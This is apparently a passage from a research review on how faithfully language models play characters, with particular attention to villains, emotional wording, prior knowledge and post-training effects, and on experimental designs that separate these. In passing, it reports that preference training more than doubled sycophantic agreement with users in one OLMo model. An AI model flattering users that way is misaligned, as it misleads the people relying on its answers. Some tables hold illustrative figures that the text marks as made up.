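The same sketches also had much less effect on GPT-4o mini. The difference between the two personalities was at most 0.01 for the calm, alarm and joy scenes, but 0.29 for anger. In full simulations that began with four panicking, highly neurotic people at one end of a line, panic spread in every run with Gemini and in none of 20 runs with GPT-4o mini. If emotional words in the sketches automatically changed a model's mood, they should have affected both models more similarly. The effect of the words may therefore vary between models, so a control experiment on one model might not settle the question for another.

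### Asking for emotion directly

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied emotion and personality separately, but they varied the emotion in the model's replies rather than in the description of the character. They had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 short conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. The prompt made the model a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. It could also include a line of adjectives for one of the five main personality traits, and an instruction to speak either as emotionally or as rationally as possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how strongly GPT-5.2's side of the conversation expressed each trait.

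The style instruction changed the model's apparent personality even when the prompt specified no trait. In casual chat, the emotional style made the model seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable. The rational style made it seem more conscientious, but less extraverted and less open to new ideas.

Nagao and colleagues used omega squared to estimate how much of the variation in each rating came from the trait adjectives and how much from the style. For the English conversations in casual chat, the results were:

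| Rated trait | Due to the trait adjectives | Due to the style |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 73% | 6% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 64% |
| Extraversion | 33% | 20% |
| Agreeableness | 10% | 45% |
| Neuroticism | 73% | 7% |

The comparison somewhat favours style, because the emotional and rational instructions are opposites, while the adjectives are only meant to increase a trait. A chat model may also be conscientious and agreeable by default, which would leave the adjectives little room to increase either rating. Still, for these two traits, a style instruction that didn't mention personality had more influence than adjectives that described it directly.

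This supports one half of the argument about repetition, that a judge perceives a different personality when a model's replies become more emotional. The other half is that emotional words in a character description make the replies more emotional. Nagao and colleagues didn't test that, because they explicitly instructed the model to express emotion and didn't add emotional words to the character description.

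Their trait adjectives provide a little evidence on that point. The neuroticism line, which includes "anxious", "tense" and "worrying", had a very large effect. The agreeableness line, which includes "kind" and "sympathetic", is also emotional, but its effect was small. The openness line, with words such as "curious" and "imaginative", is flattering but not very emotional, and its effect was as large as that of the neuroticism line. Five lines can't establish much, but the amount of emotion in the adjectives doesn't predict their effect by itself.

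The effect of an emotional style also depended on the role. It made a conscientious chat partner seem less conscientious, but not a conscientious salesperson or customer. An estimate of how much emotional language matters in casual chat may therefore be wrong for a character with a job to do. In casual chat, the neurotic persona received the highest possible neuroticism score with every style, so the experiment couldn't show whether an emotional style would otherwise have made her seem more neurotic.

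A second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave broadly similar ratings. Its correlations with the first judge ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one judge, but the prompt and the test may still overlap. The adjectives in the prompt come from a standard account of the five traits, and any judge familiar with that account may base its ratings on the same words.

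### How to separate the words from the character

None of these experiments changed how emotionally the prompt described a character while keeping the facts the same. The most direct way to do this is to compare a neutral paraphrase, like the 22-word version of Alex, with an emotional version that has the same length and facts. Researchers could check that the facts match by breaking both versions into single facts, as Jun and colleagues did with their profiles. If the neutral Alex behaves as badly as the emotional one, the facts are probably responsible.

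For cruel characters, a neutral paraphrase is never completely neutral, so researchers also need to test emotional words without the character. They could put the words in a description of something else, such as the town where Alex lives. A prompt could place the cruel Alex in either a grim, miserable town or a bright, happy one, and do the same with the kind Alex. The test could then be whether he returns a neighbour's lost wallet with the cash still in it. With made-up results:

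| | Grim town | Happy town |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel Alex returns the cash | 10% | 20% |
| Kind Alex returns the cash | 80% | 90% |

Here, Alex's character makes a difference of 70 percentage points, and the mood of the setting makes a difference of 10. In log-odds, the setting has the same effect for both characters, about 0.8. If only emotional words mattered, the two rows would be nearly identical and only the columns would differ. The model can also infer something about the people who live in a town from how the town is described, so it would be worth repeating the test with the emotional words applied to a storm or a neighbour.

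Existing prompts vary in too many ways for such comparisons, but researchers can still measure their emotional content. A valence lexicon scores each word from unpleasant to pleasant, and the average score of a prompt's words estimates its tone. A second score for intensity is also useful, because the descriptions of the kind and the evil Alex have similar amounts of emotional language but opposite valence. However, scoring words without their context can be misleading. "Harm" and "suffering" would lower the score of the kind Alex, who prevents both, and "satisfaction" would raise the score of the evil one, who gets it from causing pain. Human ratings of whole sentences would avoid most of these errors.

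A researcher can then include the scores in a regression to estimate the effect of detail among prompts with a similar tone. This works only if detail varies enough among those prompts. If detail and sentiment have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is about ten times as large, so the study would need roughly ten times as many prompts for the same precision. Li and colleagues' personas would be difficult to analyse this way, despite their number, unless the researchers compared personas of the same type.

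To avoid overlap between the wording of the prompt and the test, the answer options should describe actions in words that carry no emotion and don't appear in the prompt. Returning a wallet is suitable, as is the choice between two sales regions in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. Durupinar's test is less suitable in this respect because the model chose from labels such as "Fearful", "Angry" and "Agitated".

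When the model writes freely, there are no options to reword, but another model could reduce each reply to a plain statement of what the character did, and the judge could score only that statement. A reply full of malice in which Alex returns the wallet would count as honest. Scoring only actions would be too strict for some purposes, since a cruel remark can do harm even if no action follows. Scoring both the full reply and the plain statement would show how much of the apparent cruelty was only in the wording.

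## Why are immoral characters played less faithfully?

Many famous figures in role-play tests are villains, such as Voldemort and Hitler, and descriptions of villains tend to contain aversive words. If models play immoral characters differently, researchers who don't control for morality could mistake the difference for an effect of fame, detail or wording.

Jun and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the characters in their 211 profiles from 1 (very immoral) to 10 (very moral), using only the values in each profile. They counted characters who scored 5 or less as immoral, which gave 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. Three students labelled 40 of the profiles, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's for 90% of those profiles. The profiles in the two groups were similarly detailed, averaging 155 facts for moral characters and 142 for immoral ones.

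### Lower scores in every model

PersonaGym's interview answers receive scores from 1 to 5 on five rubrics. Jun and colleagues also used a second test, CoSER, in which one model plays three characters from the same story in a scene of 18 turns. GPT-4o then looks for flaws and deducts points for how human the characters seem, how closely they match their profiles, and how well the story works. Average CoSER scores mostly fell between 20 and 45. The table shows how many points lower the immoral characters scored:

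| Model | PersonaGym, average | PersonaGym, Toxicity Control only | CoSER, average | CoSER, character fidelity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 1.88 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.33 | 1.48 | 8.40 | 10.12 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 5.89 | 11.34 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.20 | 1.22 | 6.53 | 7.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 9.22 | 7.05 |

The PersonaGym gap comes almost entirely from one rubric, Toxicity Control. According to *MOA* (2025), a paper on training models for role-play, this rubric gives lower scores to toxic replies. A model playing a villain therefore loses points for a vicious answer to a provocative question, even if the villain would say the same thing. On the other four rubrics, which include consistency with the persona, immoral characters scored between 0.13 lower and 0.14 higher than moral ones. The PersonaGym result therefore mostly shows that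 models give more toxic answers when playing immoral characters, as they probably should, and is little evidence that they play these characters less faithfully.

CoSER provides better evidence because it scores fidelity separately. However, each score covers a whole scene, and Jun and colleagues counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were. Some "moral" scenes therefore include an immoral character, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Scenes with mostly immoral characters also scored lower for storytelling and for how human the characters seemed, so they may be harder to write. DeepSeek's overall gap is also uncertain, because it is 9.22 in the main results but 5.22 in the detailed breakdown.

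### Whether the judge prefers kindness

GPT-4o, the judge, was trained to be helpful and harmless, so it might give a faithful portrayal of a cruel character a low score because of the cruelty. Jun and colleagues tested this by giving the immoral parts of a profile more influence over the role-playing model's choice of words. The fidelity scores of immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small, whereas they should have fallen if GPT-4o simply rewarded kindness.

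This is a good argument that the judge doesn't ignore the profile. The judge could still deduct a few points for nastiness while giving more points for matching the profile, and the experiment wouldn't reveal the deduction.

Human raters, who were told not to reward or penalise a character's moral attitudes, also rated immoral characters lower. On a five-point scale, the difference in CoSER was 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.24 for Mistral Small. In PersonaGym, the differences were 0.21 and 0.13, well below the judge's 0.35 and 0.32, as one would expect if Toxicity Control had inflated the judge's gap. The sizes of the human differences are rough, because the sample covered only a fifth of the characters and each output had a single rater.

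### Selfishness matters more than malice

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, divided morality into four levels. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each level, and gave each model a name, a profile and a scene. Another model then deducted points for anything out of character. These are the average scores:

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
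| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in faithfulness comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily meaning harm. Scores fall only another 0.09 between egoists and villains, who actively try to hurt people. If the drop were mainly due to models avoiding harmful material, it should have been largest between egoists and villains.

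Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, partly because characters with negative traits lost more points on average (3.41) than those with neutral (3.23) or positive traits (3.16). These differences are small, and some traits don't fit the explanation. Cruel villains lost 3.33 points, about as many as kind characters in the flawed but good group (3.31). Loyal villains lost 3.74, although there were only 23 of them.

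Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top of a general chatbot leaderboard but came 16th out of 18 at playing villains. The researchers attribute this to strong safety training. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max did worse, and the study didn't measure how much safety training each model had received.

In the paper's main example of a bad performance, the villains are too openly hostile rather than too kind. Two schemers, Maeve and Erawan, try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept it a battle of wits. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's.

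Manipulation may be difficult to write, since a manipulative character has to say one thing while wanting another. This could explain why egoists and villains score lower, as the benchmark labels 135 of the 200 egoists and 154 of the 200 villains as manipulative, but only six of the flawed but good characters and none of the paragons. Those six lost only 3.06 points, compared with 3.42 for the manipulative egoists, which counts against this explanation, but six characters are too few to settle it.

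### Changing one character's morals

Heroes and villains differ in more than their morals, so Jun and colleagues also rewrote the same profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed the morality of every field except personal attributes such as name and age, with instructions to preserve the length, style and number of facts. In other versions, it reversed a single field. The CoSER scores changed as follows:

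| Change to the profile | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral to immoral, whole profile | −22.17 | −19.89 |
| Moral to immoral, moral principles only | −11.55 | −12.77 |
| Moral to immoral, goal only | −12.11 | −14.70 |
| Immoral to moral, whole profile | +3.47 | +1.79 |
| Immoral to moral, moral principles only | +2.23 | +0.59 |
| Immoral to moral, goal only | +0.33 | +1.15 |

On PersonaGym, making the whole profile immoral lowered the scores by 0.82 and 0.62. Toxicity Control, one of the five rubrics, could account for nearly all of the drop. If its score fell from 4.89 to the minimum of 1, the average across the rubrics would fall by 0.78.

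The CoSER changes are surprisingly lopsided. With Qwen3-235B, moral characters rewritten as immoral scored 15.89, far below the 29.66 for characters who were immoral to begin with. The rewriting itself may have contributed to the low score, for example by pairing a cruel goal with a biography that doesn't suit it.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects, assuming that rewriting lowers the score by the same number of points in either direction and that morality adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For Qwen3-235B, the morality effect is then (22.17 + 3.47)/2 = 12.8 points, and the rewriting effect is (22.17 − 3.47)/2 = 9.4 points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures are 10.8 and 9.1. On these assumptions, rewriting accounts for over two-fifths of the drop, and the remainder is much closer to the original gaps of 8.40 and 9.22.

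Prior knowledge could explain part of that loss of faithfulness. Rewriting a famous hero as a sadist conflicts with what the model knows about the character, just as a gullible Holmes does. Jun and colleagues also swapped personal attributes, including names, between similar known and invented characters, and the CoSER scores moved by only about one point. So putting an unfamiliar name on a familiar profile changes the scores little, but the swap didn't test names that conflict with the character's morals. Comparing famous heroes rewritten as immoral with invented heroes rewritten the same way would show whether that conflict matters.

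The single-field changes best separate the effect of morality from that of wording. Each of a profile's 28 fields averages about 21 words. Reversing only the goal or only the moral principles produced between 52% and 74% of the drop from reversing 23 fields together. If the drop were proportional to the amount of unpleasant vocabulary, reversing one field would have produced about 4% of it. A character's goals and moral principles therefore seem to matter much more than the number of unpleasant words in the profile.

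Jun and colleagues attribute the effect to the values because everything outside the rewritten field stayed the same. But reversing a goal changes both its facts and its vocabulary, so the wording could also contribute.

### Before and after preference training

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of post-training, so researchers can see when the gap grows. Jun and colleagues ran CoSER on OLMo 3.1 32B after instruction tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The preference training used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

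| After | Average, moral | Average, immoral | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 19.70 | 15.37 | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| Preference training | 25.42 | 17.79 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.81 | 20.28 | 15.24 | 7.58 |

The reported average gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 points to 7.63 with preference training, although the reported averages give 4.33 for the earlier figure. Fidelity accounts for almost three-quarters of the increase. Both groups' overall scores improved, but fidelity fell by nearly half for immoral characters while rising slightly for moral ones. Reinforcement learning reduced the average gap only to 6.53.

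The profiles and the judge stayed the same, so a fixed preference for kindness in the judge can't easily explain the widening. The result supports the idea that post-training adds a second prior, which pulls the model towards the assistant persona whichever character it is playing.

A gap already existed before preference training, so the result doesn't show that post-training caused all of it. That earlier version had also had some safety training. The training recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), for the closely related Olmo 3 Instruct, includes 10,957 prompts from the CoCoNot safety dataset in instruction tuning and another 2,203 in preference training. The initial gap could therefore come from instruction tuning, pretraining or the difficulty of the scenes. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to portray whatever the training.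 They also tested only one model family.

It is also unclear what in the preference data had this effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this data for OLMo 3. In 125,000 of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 came from longer conversations. Much of this training therefore favours the replies of a more capable model, rather than kindness as such. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after this stage. A similar social side effect might soften the model's portrayal of villains, but nobody has tested that.

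### The pull of the default assistant

If post-training pulls every character towards the assistant, it should also affect characters who aren't villains. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight characters, from the office manager Michael Scott to the murderous computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined. Their answers to personality questions moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model without a persona. They also refused harmful requests more often, which again brought them closer to how they behave without a persona. Fidelity declined faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, which is the assistant's usual work.

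Work on models' internal activations suggests what the pull might be. Lu and colleagues studied 275 roles and found that the main dimension along which the roles differ runs from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles like consultant and reviewer. The default assistant lies almost at the consultant end. The researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average role to the default assistant, then shifted models' activations along it to see what changed.

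Pushing models slightly away from their default assistant persona made them more likely to take on a character completely. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, normally answered a question about where it came from by saying that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing models toward the assistant persona made them less likely to give harmful answers in character, usually because they redirected the conversation to something harmless. These results are direct evidence that a model's closeness to its default persona affects how it plays a role, though the tests measured identity and harmfulness, not fidelity to a detailed profile.

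Angels and demons lie at similar distances from the assistant, but playing a demon leads to more harmful answers, so the axis doesn't simply run from good to evil. If distance from the assistant were all that made a character difficult, models should play angels as badly as demons. They probably don't, which would mean that something more specific to immoral characters is involved. The large drop at egoists does fit the distance explanation, since "narcissist" is among the roles least like the default assistant in both Gemma and Llama. But "fool" is on the same list, so if the explanation is right, models should also struggle to play fools.

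Models seem to know what immoral characters value. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 completed a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters and consistently gave low scores to care and fairness. Answering a questionnaire is easier than sustaining a deception through a scene, but the result makes it unlikely that models play these characters less faithfully simply because they don't know their values. Training can also shift the balance between faithful role-play and safe output. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B on role-play data in which the villains' share of the dialogue ranged from none to half. As that share grew, scores for role knowledge and style rose, while scores for avoiding offensive and biased content fell.

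In the log-odds account, the assistant's pull is one more term in the sum:

log-odds of B = the character's prior + evidence from the description + pull of the assistant

The pull is positive if B is something the assistant would do and negative otherwise. Suppose an invented character starts at log-odds of 0, the description adds 1.5 and the pull has strength 1. A kind character then acts kindly 92% of the time, but an equally well-described cruel character acts cruelly only 62% of the time. For the cruel character to reach 92%, its description would have to add 3.5. A famous villain whose name alone gives log-odds of 2 would reach 92% with the original description.

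Models should therefore drift less toward their assistant persona when playing famous villains than when playing invented ones, especially if the invented villains have short descriptions. The characters in the study by Jun and colleagues could be used to test the effect of fame, but the published results compare known with invented characters and moral with immoral ones separately. Testing the effect of description length would also require sparse profiles.

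## How can the effects of description, prior knowledge and wording be measured separately?

Testing famous and invented villains with both short and long profiles requires prompts that differ in only one respect at a time, and a measure of how much each prompt changes the model's responses. Research on factual questions offers a possible measure. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) introduces two scores for how much a model's answer depends on the text in its prompt and how much on what it learned in pretraining. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt says that Harry hugged Voldemort and then asks how friendly the two are. The model's knowledge of their feud should limit how much the hug affects its answer. If the prompt instead says that Susie hugged Alia, the model has little other information to use.

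### Persuasion and susceptibility

The persuasion score measures the effect of one piece of context, such as the sentence about the hug. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with the context and its answers without it:

persuasion = sum over answers a of p(a | context, query) × log [p(a | context, query) / p(a | query)]

For each possible answer, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the context to its probability without the context. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's probability with the context. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A score of 0 means that the context did not change the probability of any answer.

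The susceptibility score measures how easily context changes the answer to a question about a particular entity, such as a person or a country. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

susceptibility = sum over contexts c of p(c) × persuasion score of c

Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact, such as official languages, from a public database. For each kind, they collected 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. The entities included real people such as Adele and invented ones such as Udo König. The researchers wrote 600 contexts for each kind of fact and tested six Pythia models, which have public training text and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

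In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible to the prompt than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Very common entities were seldom highly susceptible, while rare ones could have high or low susceptibility. Prior knowledge therefore seems to reduce the prompt's effect on an answer, but not strongly or reliably.

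Adding "definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions, even though the word adds no facts. It made little difference for open questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the models may associate "definitely" with the answer "Yes".

Later work makes the effect of familiarity look weaker. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) added Llama models, including some instruction-tuned ones. With the original method, real entities were consistently, but only slightly, less susceptible than invented ones. There was no difference with a much faster method, which estimates how sharply the answers respond to tiny changes in the model's numerical representation of the question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of difference could be due to an error in the approximation. That seems plausible, since the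 fast method uses no actual contexts, and its scores for open questions correlated with the original ones at only 0.51 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The form of the prompt mattered much more in that model. Its average susceptibility was 0.27 when the prompt was a question and 1.05 when it was an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

The choice of contexts also makes these averages less informative about role-play. Only 6 of the 600 contexts that Du and colleagues used for each entity mentioned that entity, so the average may largely reflect how easily irrelevant text changes the model's answer. A character's susceptibility should instead be an average over descriptions of that character.

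### The scores applied to characters

When there are only two possible answers, the persuasion score is easy to calculate by hand. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) writes out this version for a model's choice of pronoun. If p is the probability of a behaviour with the description and q the probability without it, then

persuasion = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

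For the two made-up characters used earlier to illustrate log-odds, this gives:

| | Without and with the description | Gain in percentage points | Persuasion score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented character | 50% to 82% | 32 | 0.22 nats | 1.5 |
| Known character | 88% to 97% | 9 | 0.05 nats | 1.5 |

The persuasion score makes the description seem about four times as influential for the invented character, so the score has the same ceiling problem as percentages.

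The comparison also changes with the descriptions a researcher samples. Suppose a description contradicts the expected behaviour and lowers its log-odds by 1.5. The known character falls from 88% to 62% and the invented one from 50% to 18%, and both changes score about 0.22. So the known character looks much harder to influence than the invented one when the descriptions agree with its reputation, but about equally hard when they contradict it.

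A researcher who wants to know what a description adds should compare it with the bare name. In the formal definition by Du and colleagues, p(a | query) is instead the model's average answer over all the contexts, rather than its answer to the bare question. If ten descriptions each raise the invented character's probability from 50% to 82%, each one scores 0.22 compared with the bare name but 0 compared with their own average, because they all have the same effect.

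The persuasion score also ignores direction, since a fall from 50% to 18% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 82%. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer the context moves the model to an answer the researcher chooses. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the target's probability, or 0.32 and 0.09 for the two characters. Another version gives partial credit to answers near the target, so if the target is a rating of 9, a 7 counts as closer than a 3. Both versions still have a ceiling, because context can't move a model much closer to an answer to which it already gives a high probability.

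One of their experiments also shows how an average can mislead. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct placed sentences from British party manifestos on a left-right scale, with or without a detailed technical definition of the terms. On average, the definition moved the answers towards experts' ratings by less than a tenth of the standard deviation across sentences. It improved the answers for some sentences and worsened them for others. A detailed character description could likewise change many individual choices while hardly moving the average.

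### Characters who answer in their own words

Both kinds of score need a finite list of answers. Du and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the next token, which is the first word or piece of a word in the answer. This works well enough for the capital of a country, but a character's reply may start with "Well" whether the character goes on to forgive someone or threaten them, so the first token may not distinguish the two. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting free text into a limited number of categories.

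Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, do much the same with whole stories. They took 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, chosen so that none of the six models tested could continue the text or identify the characters once the names were masked. They stopped each story partway through and had the models play out the rest. At each important decision, they also generated the action from a prompt that left out the character's personality but kept the name, location and factual memories. A judge that couldn't see which prompt had produced an action gave it one of five labels: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line (for example, by threats or theft).

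In about three-quarters of decisions, the action the model chose without the personality profile already fit that profile. Adding the profile changed the action's label to one that fit the character in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. A model can therefore score high on fidelity because the character would do what the model would have done anyway. Interviews with the characters didn't reveal this, since the correlation between how well a character expressed its traits in an interview and how often its profile changed its choices ranged from −0.22 to 0.09.

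The true influence of the profiles was probably larger. Characters who still had their personalities produced the story leading up to each decision, so some of that influence survived the removal. Zhang and colleagues treat the 7% to 18% as a lower bound for this reason. The five labels also miss differences in how a character acts, such as whether they press somebody by pleading or by nagging. Because Zhang and colleagues ran each condition once, they have two labels for each decision, but a persuasion score needs two sets of probabilities.

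Zhang and colleagues point out that a chat model given no personality falls back on its default assistant persona. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the pretraining prior. To measure what pretraining contributes, a researcher would also need to run the same scenes on a base model.

### An experiment with eight conditions

A persuasion score measures the effect of a whole description, including its facts, length and tone. Separating these takes a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors. With a known or invented character, a sparse or dense description, and neutral or affective wording, there are eight conditions. Suppose that the measure is how often the character makes a hostile choice, such as exposing a rival's secret. These figures are all made up:

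| | Sparse, neutral | Dense, neutral | Sparse, affective | Dense, affective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented character | 20% | 24% | 38% | 42% |
| Known character | 60% | 61% | 66% | 67% |

For the invented character, hostile choices rise from 20% with a plain one-line prompt (first column) to 42% with a vivid full page (last column). The middle columns show that detail adds 4 of those 22 points and affective wording adds 18. Someone who compared only the first and last columns could wrongly attribute the whole increase to detail.

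The same mistake can distort the interaction contrast. From the first column to the last, the gain is 7 points for the known character and 22 for the invented one, a contrast of −15. Detail accounts for only −3 of this, because it adds 1 point for the known character and 4 for the invented one. Wording accounts for the other −12, because it adds 6 points for the known character and 18 for the invented one. The total contrast is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that detail matters more when the model has no prior knowledge. Switching to log-odds doesn't fix this, because wording still accounts for about four-fifths of the contrast.

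Small effects also take far more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point effect of wording at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 100 answers with each kind of wording. Detecting the 4-point effect of detail would take about 2,000 answers at each level of detail, even if the answers were independent. A researcher running a small study could easily find the effect of wording, miss the effect of detail, and wrongly conclude that detail has no effect.

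*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses a similar design to study how models behave in classic psychology experiments. The prompt either names the experiment, such as Asch's test of conformity, or presents the task as a routine exercise. The material is either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, with strings of symbols in place of Asch's lines. The model has no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. Each combination is run with 20 random seeds. The design can separate the effect of recognizing the experiment from the effect of the persona, much as a role-play study needs to separate the effect of recognizing Holmes from the effect of his description.

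A smaller design can answer a narrower question. *Back in Style* (2026) tests two ways of writing a persona on each of two models to see whether the richer version helps the stronger model more.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) shows how changing two things at once can obscure the cause of a result. Simulated clients judged revisions to the letter that sets out the terms for hiring a firm. With personas in the prompt, they accepted a combined revision 17.25 percentage points more often than one that changed only the section on liability. Without personas, they accepted it 15.50 points less often. But the researchers had also assembled the two sets of prompts differently, so they say they cannot attribute the reversal to the personas alone.

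### Checks on the characters, prompts and judge

Even with a full set of conditions, the comparison works only if each prompt gives or withholds the information it is supposed to. The first check is whether the model can recognise a character without the name. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) replaces the played character's name with a placeholder but leaves the other names in place. A prompt for Harry Potter can therefore still mention Ron and Hermione, from which the model can probably identify him easily.

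The simplest test is to show the model the anonymised description in a separate conversation and ask who it describes. A correct answer could be a lucky guess, since the model might answer Sherlock Holmes for any Victorian detective. Zhang used twin scenes to measure guessing about hidden facts, and the same method would work here. A researcher could write a twin of each description that changes the identifying details, such as the violin and Baker Street, but keeps the traits. If the model's answer is Holmes for 70% of the original descriptions and 20% of the twins, those details account for about 50 percentage points. The test is also useful for invented characters, since one of them may closely resemble Holmes.

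The length of a persona description needs to be controlled separately from its content. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) had two models write code as one of two software engineers, as a librarian, or without a persona. The librarian's description is as long as the engineers' but contains nothing about engineering, so length can't explain a difference between the engineers' code and the librarian's. Without the librarian, one might wrongly attribute any difference between the engineers' code and the no-persona code to engineering knowledge.

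Even so, one engineer's description mentions that his code tends to be short, which the researchers treat as a confound. The librarian's life story may also affect the output, because a model may act on facts that have nothing to do with the task. A role-play study could lengthen the prompt without adding facts about the character by using padding on another subject, such as the history of the local drains. The padding should also be emotionally neutral.

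Each condition also needs several paraphrases. With only one version of the dense prompt, a researcher can't tell the effect of detail from the effect of a phrase that happens to work well. Zhang found that changing both the layout of a scene and the character description raised the use of forbidden knowledge from near zero to 13 and 21 percentage points in two proprietary models. Paraphrases should differ in vocabulary as well as word order, particularly where the description shares words with the test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that the wording of its own one-sentence personas overlaps with several of the behaviours it measures. Counting words is a simple way to look for overlap. Wang and colleagues listed 18 words connected with the actions in their games, such as "conversation" and "verify", and counted how often each description used them.

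The judge shouldn't be shown which condition produced a reply. If it sees the description used in the prompt, it can tell whether the prompt was dense or sparse, and may hold replies to dense prompts to a higher standard. It still needs a description of the character to score fidelity, so it can be given the same full, neutrally worded profile for every condition. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* also restores the original names in the replies before scoring them, so that placeholders don't reveal the condition.

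However, a language model used as a judge has its own prior knowledge of famous characters. It might notice a mistake about Holmes that it would miss in an invented detective, or rate a dull line as witty because it is attributed to Holmes. Scoring plain actions should reduce this problem. Asking the judge to guess the condition would also show whether the blinding worked.

Finally, the analysis should treat the characters as a random sample from a larger population. A thousand answers from ten characters contain much less information about fame than a thousand answers from a thousand characters, because answers from the same character tend to resemble one another. If each of n characters gives m answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same character is r, the effective number of independent answers is

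nm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

With 10 characters, 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.1 between answers for the same character, the effective sample size is about 92. More answers per character would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100 with ten characters and this correlation.

Differences between characters are hardest to separate from the effect of fame, because each character is either known or invented. Description density and wording can vary within a character, so comparing versions of the same character largely removes those differences. A detailed description might still help some characters more than others. A mixed-effects regression can account for this by letting the baseline score and the effects of density and wording vary by character. The same reasoning applies to paraphrases and questions.

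### Whether an effect holds in another setting

Even a well-controlled experiment uses particular questions, prompts and models, and its results may not hold for others. Zhou and colleagues tested whether measured persona effects predict what happens in other settings. They defined each effect as the change in the log-odds of one answer over another when one persona attribute changes, such as risk tolerance going from low to high. They covered 57 attributes, fitted their predictions on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

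They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models and estimated a gain for each attribute, the factor by which training multiplied its effect. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks, so a single gain for all attributes could not describe both changes. Separate gains predicted results on the new questions better than a single gain, by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, where a point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects. The improvement in the other five models was not statistically significant.

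Persona effects can carry over to new questions in the same model, but they carried over poorly to other models. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 ways of using one model's gains to predict another's effects, adjusting only the gains' overall strength. In 40 cases, these gains predicted the effects less accurately than a single gain fitted to the new model. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses, but the median benefit was only 0.03 points.

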